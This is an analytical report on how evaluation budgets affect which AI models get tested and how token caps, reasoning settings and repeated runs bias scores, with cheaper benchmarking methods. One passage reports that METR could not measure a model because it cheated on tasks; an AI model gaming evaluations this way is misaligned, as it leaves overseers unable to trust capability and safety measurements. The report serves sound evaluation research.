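Tight budgets mainly exclude the most expensive models and reasoning settings. When testers cite price as the reason for a missing result, the model is usually a flagship or an even more expensive one. Testers also leave out many small models, but these cost so little to run that the reason is more likely to be staff time, access or the tester's priorities.

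### Results that testers cut because of price

The clearest case is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's flagship, on the web tasks of Online Mind2Web. They estimated that this would cost about $20,000, which would have raised the project's $40,000 bill by half. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 instead, for $1,577, or $1,610 with high reasoning effort.

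HAL's team completed 106 of 108 evaluations, which covered 12 combinations of model and effort setting on nine benchmarks. Some models ran at two settings, and the two missing evaluations were Claude Opus 4.1 with and without high reasoning on Online Mind2Web. Opus 4.1 was the most expensive model, but the team did pay to run it on the other eight benchmarks, including $1,351 for one pass on 50 software problems. The budget ruled it out only on Online Mind2Web, which was already HAL's most expensive benchmark, at an average of over $450 per evaluation, compared with $13 for the cheapest.

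WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks, had the same problem on a much smaller scale. Its author built the automated version part-time over about two months and probably spent less than $200 on API use. OpenAI's o1-preview cost about $2 per run on each task, and the author gave it only a third as many runs as the other models, presumably to save money. Even so, o1-preview and o1-mini accounted for most of the spending. If o1-preview's share was $100, giving it as many runs as the others would have cost $300, more than the author spent on all the models together.

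ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, limits spending to $10,000 for each run on the hidden tasks it uses for its main leaderboard. It makes only one run instead of averaging several.

Most models cost far less than that. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gave costs for 14 systems on ARC-AGI-1, where a model has to work out the rule behind a grid puzzle. OpenAI's o3-preview cost $200 a task at its low setting, so a run would reach the $10,000 limit after 50 tasks. The other 13 systems combined cost $7.42 a task. The most expensive of those, o3-pro at high effort, cost $4.16 a task, so $10,000 would cover about 2,400 tasks.

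A tester who skipped o3-preview would have missed the best result. It scored 75.7%, about 15 percentage points more than the next system, the released version of o3 at high effort. But the released version cost only $0.50 a task, 99.75% less than o3-preview.

The limit also applies to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for a newer test in which models play unfamiliar games. The leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. More expensive ones can appear on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, whose entries ARC Prize does not verify by default. One entry there, DreamTeam, uses six cooperating agents and scored 38.1% on the public games at a cost of $18,000. Another entry scored 63.1% for $4,788. The limit would exclude DreamTeam but allow the higher-scoring entry.

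These cases include a handful of omissions, but testers may not report every model they leave out. A tester who never considers a model because of its price has no missing result to explain. Researchers who plan a study around $1,000 of credits would probably choose affordable models from the start.

### Gaps with other causes

Testers left out some expensive models because they couldn't reach them through an API. To compare models on *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the hardest level of its mathematics benchmark, Epoch AI had staff enter problems into the developers' web apps and grade the answers by hand. OpenAI then released an API for one of the models, GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI also ran it with its usual software. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each run, and eight different problems across the two.

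Manual testing also limits the number of runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs to find out how many problems at least one model could solve. It included 32 runs of GPT-5 but only one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which staff evaluated manually. More money for tokens wouldn't have helped with Deep Think unless Epoch AI could also have automated the testing.

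High reasoning settings can also be missing from results for technical reasons. ARC Prize often tests a model at several settings, but requests at the higher ones sometimes time out, and retries don't always work. It promises to explain any setting it leaves out. Because the most expensive settings are also the most likely to time out, a missing "high" result doesn't necessarily mean the tester couldn't afford it.

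Sometimes it isn't clear whether cost is the reason a model is left out. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it rescored a selection of notable models first. Scores for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT Pro models were to follow shortly, according to posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. These models are expensive, but Epoch AI gave no reason for the order, and a short delay could just as well come from a queue of work.

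A model's behaviour can also prevent a reliable measurement. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June 2026, METR could not give a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. METR had access to the model and had run it, so the cost of running it did not cause this gap.

At Princeton University's *HAL*, a change of priorities now matters much more to which models get tested than the $20,000 the project once saved. The team says it has paused adding new models while it studies how reliable agents are. The site's total number of runs did not change between April and November 2026, and none of the top-ranked agents on its nine benchmarks uses a model newer than Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The pause keeps out cheap new models as well as expensive ones. Money may have played some part, since a richer project could hire people to do both jobs, but the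 team gives its research focus as the reason.

ARC Prize says it can't verify every submission because of cost, staffing and secrecy. To test a model through an API, it has to send its hidden tasks to another company. It requires the company not to keep them, but accepts that some may leak over time. Each additional model tested this way adds to that risk, and more money can't restore lost secrecy unless it is spent on new tasks.

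ARC Prize also requires commercial APIs to have gross revenue of more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a developer with that many paying customers is under commercial pressure to make its model generally useful and is less likely to tune it to one benchmark. The rule can keep a small company's model off the main leaderboard even if testing it would cost only a few dollars.

In some tests, people are the main expense. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Testing a third model would have required another group of participants with eight hours each,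 however cheap the model's tokens were. Tests like this are likely to cover few models, and this one can't compare developers because both models came from the same company.

### How many of the tested models are flagships?

Counting the models that testers ran tells us more than their stated reasons do. The count below uses three lists: the dated log on METR's time-horizon page, the nine models in HAL's 2025 paper, and five models from Epoch AI's main comparisons on MirrorCode, its long programming benchmark.

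A model counts as a flagship if it was its developer's most capable general or coding model around the time of its release. A smaller model that the developer sold alongside a stronger one counts as a cheaper closed model. Any model with downloadable weights counts as open-weight, whatever its size or strength. Each name counts once per list, and METR's entry for several Qwen models counts as one because their names aren't in the log.

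| List | Flagships | Cheaper closed models | Open-weight models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's log, March 2025 to May 2026 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| HAL's paper, September 2025 prices | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| MirrorCode, main comparisons in 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Three models are hard to classify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts as a flagship because it did better than Claude Opus 4.1 on two of HAL's benchmarks, although it was cheaper. Claude Mythos Preview also counts as one, although only selected organisations could use it. GPT-4.1 counts as one because Kapoor and colleagues grouped it with the frontier models. Reclassifying all three would lower the flagship totals, but flagships would still be the largest group in METR's log.

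METR's log isn't complete either. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data covers 26 models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also mentions evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which are missing from the log. Adding those three would barely change the share of flagships, from 15 of 21 models to 17 of 24. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated newer public models in November 2026, so the log covers only METR's older test.

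METR and HAL have both tested models other than flagships. METR has measured gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, Kimi K2 Thinking, two DeepSeek models and several from Qwen. HAL's team also ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, soon after its release. Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* reports that gpt-oss scored 11% on a test of reproducing scientific papers, and DeepSeek V3 scored 18%. For MirrorCode, the table lists only the five models in the main comparisons, so Epoch AI may also have run cheaper ones.

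Epoch AI tests much weaker models when the test is cheap. It ran Yi-34B-Chat, a Chinese open-weight model, 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. The model averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and had trouble writing its answers in the required format. Epoch AI would probably not pay for 90 long MirrorCode runs to confirm that such a model fails.

METR also shifted toward flagship models over time. Seven of the first 13 models in the log, up to Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, were flagships. All eight models that METR added from December 2025 to May 2026 were flagships. By then METR was giving priority to very strong models, which explains the shift better than token prices do.

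METR has no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It tested the Kimi and Qwen models months earlier, so it did not choose them over these flagships. By 2026 it was measuring only flagships and still couldn't measure them all. It measured eight and named three that it hadn't, so about a quarter of these 11 had no result.

The three lists in the table have 35 entries but only 25 different models, because testers often choose the same ones. Seven of HAL's nine models are also in METR's log. Eighteen of the 25 are flagships, five are open-weight, and two (o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are cheaper closed models. METR's log has no Claude Haiku or Gemini Flash models, although these would be among the cheapest to run.

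Cheaper closed models may be missing because testers have less reason to prioritize them. They are too weak to matter much for METR's work on risk, and they don't help Epoch AI study open-weight models.

### Why would a small budget favour expensive models?

Cost alone pushes testers towards models that are cheap to test. The 2025 figures in *Benchmarking Costs Climb* work out at roughly $433 for each reasoning model that Artificial Analysis tested and $30 for each other model. If the company had only wanted the most results for its money, it would have dropped the reasoning models first.

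A tester chooses flagships only if it values one flagship result more than the small-model results the same money would buy. How many it would buy depends on what the tester pays for besides tokens. Suppose a tester has $84,000, and tokens for one full test cost $6,000 for a flagship and $300 for a small model. The table compares a fully automated test with one that also needs $8,000 of staff time per model.

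| Invented test | Cost per flagship | Cost per small model | What $84,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | $6,000 | $300 | 14 flagships or 280 small models |
| With staff time | $14,000 | $8,300 | 6 flagships or 10 small models |
| With staff time and free tokens | $8,000 | $8,000 | 10 models of either kind |

In the automated test, the tester gives up 20 small models for each flagship, so it should test the flagship only if it values that one result more than the other 20 combined. In the test with staff time, it gives up fewer than two small models per flagship, so even a mild preference for flagships is enough to justify testing one. If tokens are free, a small model costs as much to test as a flagship, and the tester has no financial reason to choose the small one.

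Staff time therefore pushes testers towards flagships more than token prices do. This fits the real cases fairly well. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis cover many small models with mostly automated tests, whereas METR spends one to two weeks on each model and has recently measured only flagships. Donated tokens could narrow coverage at an organisation like METR, because they remove the saving from choosing a cheaper model.

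Some budgets are too small to test any flagship. With $3,000, the tester in the automated example could test ten small models but no flagships. WeirdML was close to this situation, since one expensive model could have used up its whole budget. Small budgets therefore don't always lead to flagship-only testing. A tester with very little money may have to test only cheap models, while one with more money but few staff may test only flagships.

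The value of a result also depends on the test. METR's time horizon, for example, may not distinguish weak models well. Fithian found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two. Two small models with time horizons of five and 20 minutes could therefore be almost equally capable. The scale separates models better above 30 minutes, which gives METR another reason to spend its staff time on strong models.

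For a tester tracking how dangerous abilities spread to cheap or open-weight models, evaluating 20 small models could easily be more useful than evaluating one flagship.

### Do donors' models get tested more?

Developers that give METR free access appear more often in its log. Of the 21 entries, 16 (76%) come from three companies that have donated access. OpenAI has eight, Anthropic six and Google two. The other five come from companies that METR doesn't name as donors, with two from DeepSeek and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and xAI.

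Most of this probably reflects the strength of the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make many of the most capable ones, so a tester interested in frontier risk would choose their models even at full price. Free tokens are not enough to get a model tested, since Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens but neither has a model in the log.

The five entries from non-donors don't rule out an effect from donations either. Four are open-weight models, which METR can get from other hosts without the developer's help. Expensive closed models from companies that don't donate would be a better test, because free tokens would save the most money on those. xAI is the only such company in this log. METR measured Grok 4 and skipped Grok 4.3, but it also skipped Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from donors. Two models from one company are too few to show whether donations matter.

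The evidence from HAL is similarly mixed. When Kapoor and colleagues published their paper, they had API credits from OpenAI, and four of their nine models came from OpenAI. Two came from Anthropic, two from DeepSeek and one from Google. The only model they skipped because of its price was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and they had no credits from Anthropic. But Opus 4.1 cost 12 times as much as GPT-5 per input token and 7.5 times as much per output token, so it would have been the obvious one to cut anyway. The team also paid to run both of its Anthropic models at two effort settings, but ran GPT-5 at only one.

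The largest imbalance is in the number of runs on FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create. Of the 127 pooled runs, at least 68 were of OpenAI's models: 32 of GPT-5, 20 of o4-mini and 16 of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI carried out the ChatGPT Agent runs itself, and Epoch AI graded them. Epoch AI wanted to find every problem that some model could solve, so it didn't need equal numbers of runs. But it would be unfair to use the same data to compare how many problems each developer's models had ever solved, because a model with more runs has more chances to solve each problem. One extra run raised GPT-5 Pro's total from six solved problems to eight.

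One can infer from these lists that donations might affect how much testing a model gets, but not that they decide which models get tested. To separate the effect of donations from the effect of capability, testers would have to publish which models they rejected and who paid for each run.

### What is lost when cheaper models go untested

A tester who runs only flagship models can miss a cheap model that performs just as well. In HAL's results, the most expensive run was among the best choices for its cost on only one of nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, was among the best choices for its cost on seven. This is partly because it is so cheap, since even a weak model can be the best choice on a very small budget.

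In other cases, the cheaper run is at least as accurate. On SciCode, o4-mini at low effort solved 9.2% of the problems for $1.74. OpenAI's larger o3 also solved 9.2%, for $111, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 7.7% for $625. A tester who skipped the o4-mini run would have overestimated the cost of reaching 9.2%. The result doesn't show that o4-mini is the better programmer, because the larger models used a scaffold with tools and o4-mini answered directly.

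Low prices also matter for misuse because they let an attacker try many times. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, costs one-eightieth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose that, at this price ratio, a flagship model succeeds at a harmful task half the time and a small model succeeds 5% of the time. If both use the same number of tokens per attempt, 80 attempts with the small model cost as much as one with the flagship. If those 80 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%.

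Real attempts aren't fully independent, so a calculation that treats them as independent overstates the danger. METR found that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help only with the mixed group, and an attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. But testers can only learn how large the mixed group is for a small model by running it several times on the same tasks, which is cheap for a model that size.

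Testing only flagship models can also distort comparisons between developers. If company A has the stronger flagship but company B has the stronger small model, a flagship-only test would put A ahead, although most of B's customers might be using a more capable model than most of A's. The test could also misrepresent the companies' safety work if one applies weaker safeguards to its small models.

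HAL's paper includes only one Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Readers can compare it with o4-mini, but they can't compare Google's best model with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The paper also has no Opus result on Online Mind2Web, where Claude Sonnet 4 was used as a cheaper substitute. GPT-5 narrowly beat Sonnet 4, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic had the better web agent.

Scores from elsewhere often can't fill such gaps. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on the models they had chosen. They found that only two of their nine benchmarks had results for four or more of those models using the same scaffold (agent software). A reader who combined scores from several sources would often be comparing different scaffolds as well as different models.

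When a few testers each have good reason to skip a small model, it can also be left out of wider comparisons. Epoch AI, for example, excludes any model with fewer than four benchmark scores from its combined capability index because the estimate would be too uncertain. Flagship models are much less likely to be excluded this way, since nearly every tester tries to run them. A flagship can miss one result because the test would cost $20,000 and still have plenty of others.

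## Do spending limits make tested models look weaker than they are?

Even when testers evaluate a model, the test may be too limited to show what it can do. Testers save money by setting a low token cap, choosing a lower reasoning setting or running each task only a few times. A low cap can reduce scores a lot, especially for newer models on long tasks. The effect of a lower reasoning setting is harder to predict. Fewer runs don't lower the average score, but they make it less certain and make rare behaviour easy to miss.

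### Low token caps

To find out how many failures a token cap caused, a tester has to raise it and see whether the score goes up.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, ran on five benchmarks with higher caps than usual. Each model attempted each task ten times. It could keep submitting new answers during an attempt, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

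| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens per run) | Raised cap | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

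The first two gains are small because the usual caps on those benchmarks are already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 research summary, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. A tester who capped tokens at 1 million to save money would miss most of that gain. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it varied widely between models and the experiment used only 12 problems.

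The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they didn't, so some of the larger gain came from extra guesses. The higher figure is a poor guide to how useful a model is to someone who can't check its answers. It is more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked.

Scores levelled off at very different token counts. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as level if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones were generally still improving at 10 million. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving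 at the 10-million cap, though slowly.

Caps matter more in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests capped at 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. The runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. McFadyen and colleagues used results from five runs of each of 71 tasks of this kind, which would cost about $3,550 per model at the average price.

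AISI also calculated how the cap changes a model's time horizon, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long requires about five to ten times as many tokens from an agent, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

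AISI had kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare results over time, and it acknowledged that this understated the best models' abilities. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap also understates how fast models are improving. For models released in the year before the July summary, AISI found that time horizons grew about 60% faster with the 50-million-token cap than with the lower one.

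Models gained less from very high caps on METR's software tasks. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget METR had used at the time. Tokens beyond the first 5 million made only a modest difference. METR's chart for GPT-5 also flattens as spending rises. Raising spending 24-fold, from about $10 to about $240 a task, lengthened the time horizon less than threefold, from roughly 45 minutes to two hours.

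These results don't necessarily conflict with AISI's. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and few of the tasks it could solve would have needed tens of millions of tokens. AISI's tests included newer models, and hacking tasks may allow more trial and error. The 5-million figure is therefore a poor guide for capping today's models on week-long tasks.

Other spending limits can have a similar effect. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports results from FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published in October. FrontierML has 21 long machine-learning tasks and gives the agent 12 hours and a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data. The wallet limits what the agent can try, although it isn't a token cap.

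| Model | Score with $10 | Score with $50 | Score with $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gained about three points each time its budget doubled, with no sign of levelling off by $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, gained less than one point per doubling. The gap between them grew from 20 points to 29, so the smaller budget understated the stronger model's lead.

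AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget on its cybersecurity tests added about the same amount to the success rate. This makes high scores expensive to measure. If a doubling adds three percentage points, raising the success rate by 12 points takes 16 times the budget.

### Lower reasoning settings

A higher reasoning setting doesn't always raise the score. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues compared o4-mini at low and high effort, and three Claude models with reasoning switched off and at "high". The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

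For the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 for every call to the model. We therefore can't tell from HAL's comparisons what a much larger allowance would have done. The differences could also be partly luck, since three lucky successes on a 50-task benchmark raise the score by six percentage points.

HAL's result is a good reason not to assume that the most expensive setting is the best, but it doesn't show that testers can safely use a cheap one. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on GPQA Diamond depended partly on higher spending per run, including on longer reasoning. The benefit of spending more depends on both the task and the model, and all of HAL's models date from 2025.

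A low reasoning setting can therefore make a model look weaker or slightly stronger than it would at a high one. The setting can also interact with the token cap. If reasoning tokens count towards the cap, raising the reasoning setting without raising the cap leaves the agent fewer tokens for the task itself. The score could then fall even though the extra reasoning was useful.

### Few repeated runs

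Repeating a test makes the average score more certain, but only up to a point. Suppose a tester runs *n* tasks *k* times each. The variance of the average score, which measures how far it is likely to be off by chance, is:

variance = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*n* × *k*)

*B* is the variation between tasks, which is large if the model finds some tasks easy and others impossible. *W* is the average variation within a task, which is large if the model often solves a task on one run and fails it on the next. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

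For example, suppose a model always solves a third of 100 tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, which is roughly the split METR found for GPT-5. The model's average score is 50%. Two-thirds of the tasks have a success rate 0.5 away from that average, so *B* is 2/3 × 0.5², or 0.167. Only the tasks it solves half the time vary from run to run, so *W* is 1/3 × 0.25, or 0.083.

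The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of the variance and the typical size of a chance error. It assumes each run costs $6. The last column is for a behaviour that appears in only one of the 100 tasks, on 10% of that task's runs.

| Runs per task | Cost | Standard error of the average | Chance of seeing the rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | 5.0 points | 10% |
| 5 | $3,000 | 4.3 points | 41% |
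| 10 | $6,000 | 4.2 points | 65% |
| 30 | $18,000 | 4.1 points | 96% |

Going from one run to ten costs another $5,400 and reduces the standard error by less than a point. More runs of the same 100 tasks can never bring the error below 4.1 points, because the tester may have happened to choose unusually easy or hard tasks. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would cost $6,000, the same as ten runs of the 100, and reduce the error to 1.6 points, but someone would have to write the other 900 tasks.

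METR's estimates are imprecise even though it runs each task six times. It estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR had too few long tasks to narrow that range. Faulty tasks can also change the estimates. When METR left out seven problematic ones, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

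Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks. If the tasks are unusually hard, both models do worse, and much of that error cancels out. Repeats also help a tester who only wants to know how a model does on these particular 100 tasks, because then only the second term matters. Ten runs reduce the standard error from 2.9 points to 0.9.

Testing for rare dangerous behaviour is different because the tester is looking for a single event. In the example, going from one run to ten hardly changes the precision of the average but raises the chance of seeing the behaviour from 10% to 65%. If the behaviour appeared in one of every 1,000 runs on any task, a tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would cost $18,000 at $6 a run. If a company's customers made a million such runs a day, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times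 a day.

As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour doesn't appear in *m* independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*m*. After 100 such runs, the rate could still be as high as 3%. This limit applies only to situations like those tested, so the tester also needs varied tasks. A METR researcher estimated that measuring the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

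With a fixed number of tokens, doing more runs means making each one shorter. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did better with one long run. Splitting the tokens helped on FrontierMath only when the total was at least 9 million, so a tester with fewer tokens is better off with one long run.

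### Testing many models lightly or a few thoroughly

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more models and testing each one more thoroughly. On FrontierML, the wallets for one pass through all 21 tasks cost at most $210 per model at the lowest level and $4,200 at the highest. With $42,000 for wallets, a tester could evaluate 200 models at the lowest level or ten at the highest.

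The cheap version would show that Claude Opus 5.5 is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, since it leads at both levels, but would underestimate what Claude Opus 5.5 can do by at least 13 points. Light testing can also rank models in the wrong order. On METR's chart of time horizons against token use, o1 does better than the newer o3 and GPT-5 with few tokens but worse with many. METR warns that differences between scaffolds make such comparisons rough.

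Whether to run many light tests or a few thorough ones depends on what the tester wants to know. Many light tests are suitable for finding out which cheap models a person with little money could misuse, because that person would also be limited to light use. They can also show how quickly an ability is spreading among developers. A few thorough tests are better for finding out whether any model can do something dangerous, because the tester has to know what the strongest models can do with plenty of tokens.

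METR has chosen to test thoroughly and accepts that it may skip some releases. Part of the extra work is finding a good scaffold. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own. The task sets weren't identical, but the gap is large. Testers who evaluate many models lightly often use one scaffold for all of them, which can put some models at a disadvantage.

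### How much a low score proves

A low score under a tight spending limit is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a computer network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, all of them would have failed, including those that could complete the attack with more.

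In less extreme cases, the strength of the evidence from a failure depends on how often a capable model would pass. Suppose a tester initially sees a 50% chance that a model can carry out an attack. If a capable model would pass the test 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 9%. If a tight spending cap means a capable model would pass only 10% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 47%. A success is strong evidence in both cases, provided the model didn't cheat.

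This matters most when a developer or government uses the result to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. An attacker isn't bound by the tester's spending cap, and an attack that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year. A tester who reports only the score under the cap could therefore conclude that a model falls below a safety threshold that it would cross with a larger budget.

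Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March tests, suggests choosing a spending cap by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the cap is so low that almost every run fails. It falls as the cap rises, then goes up again as more of the money goes to runs that fail anyway. An attack is cheapest at the lowest point, but models may keep solving more tasks at higher caps, so a tester who stops there can still underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

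Testers can better judge whether a cap is too low by publishing how the score changes with spending and how many runs reach the cap. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models feedback on their answers, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench used up all their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the other failed runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. Raising the cap would probably do little to improve scores on SWE-Bench Pro, although a different scaffold might help. On TerminalBench, a higher cap could turn some failures into successes, but probably not many, since the last increase added only 1.3 points.

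## Can cheaper test methods bring more models within reach?

Cheaper methods can let a tester rank many more models, often for less than half the usual token cost. They are much less reliable for checking whether a new model has a dangerous ability, because most depend on how earlier models behaved.

### Running fewer tasks

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied which tasks testers can drop without changing the ranking of agents. The data came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and seven of HAL's benchmarks. The method works like this:

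1. Collect the results of agents that have already attempted every task.
2. Calculate each task's pass rate, the share of those agents that solved it.
3. Keep only the tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70%.
4. Run new agents on these tasks alone, and rank them by their scores.

A task does little to distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones if nearly all or nearly none of them solve it. The information a task gives about the agents' ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of agents that solve it. This product is 0.25 when half of them solve the task, but only about 0.05 when 95% do.

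The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. At median costs, it would save about $447 of the $723 needed to test one agent on the six benchmarks from HAL, if cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks.

To test the method on unfamiliar scaffolds, Ndzomga chose the tasks without any results from one scaffold and then ranked the agents that used it. The correlation between rankings on the chosen tasks and on the full benchmark averaged 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.98 on Terminal-Bench, which provides the best evidence because its agents used 23 scaffolds, while each HAL benchmark had only two. For agents submitted later than those used to choose the tasks, the average was 0.95. Choosing tasks at random worked nearly as well on some benchmarks, but one random selection on Online Mind2Web gave a correlation of only 0.54.

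The short test predicted absolute scores much less well than rankings. Ndzomga measured how accurately it predicted full scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every agent. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the scaffold was unfamiliar. On Online Mind2Web it fell below zero, although the short test still ranked agents well.

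The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. Only four of SciCode's 65 tasks had pass rates in the right range, so the filter failed on that benchmark. At least five to ten agents also have to attempt every task before the filter can be used. A full run on Online Mind2Web costs a median of $276, and a shortened one about $87. With $5,520, a tester could run 20 agents in full, or ten in full and another 31 on the short version. If others have already published full results, the tester can skip the ten full runs and save much more.

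*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing tasks for estimating an agent's success rate. With only a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those with pass rates closest to 50% gave a typical error of 12.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for choosing at random. This was a harsher test than Ndzomga intended, since it used fewer tasks and treated the score on them as an estimate of the full benchmark score. But it shows why a tester shouldn't report a score on medium-difficulty tasks as a score on the whole benchmark.

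A method that needs no past results did better. It sorts tasks into groups by features such as their source, length and whether they contain an error message, and picks from each group in turn. For OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex, this cut the cost of SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47 and changed the success rate by only 0.8 points. But the method isn't reliable on every benchmark. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its typical error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 when tasks were chosen at random.

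How many more models a tester can cover depends on its other costs. In the earlier example with an $84,000 budget, cutting the tokens by 60% would let the tester cover 35 flagships instead of 14 if the test is automated, but only eight instead of six if each model also needs $8,000 of staff time.

### Stopping runs early

Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval method keeps all the tasks but ends some runs before the agent has finished. In one software task, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 but kept testing it until step 45. Stopping at step 23 would have given the same result at about half the cost.

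EarlyEval learns to recognise such moments from the complete logs of other agents on the same benchmark. It trains two small statistical models, one to predict success and one to predict failure, using signals such as repeated actions, error messages and how long ago the agent last edited a file. After every step of a new run, each model estimates the probability of its outcome. If either estimate reaches a chosen threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result.

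Shi and colleagues tested this on more than 21,000 past runs, always leaving the agent under test out of the training data. For Terminal-Bench, they also left out every agent that shared its model or, in a separate test, its scaffold.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Fewer steps | Fewer input tokens | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
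| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 90% | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 90% | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
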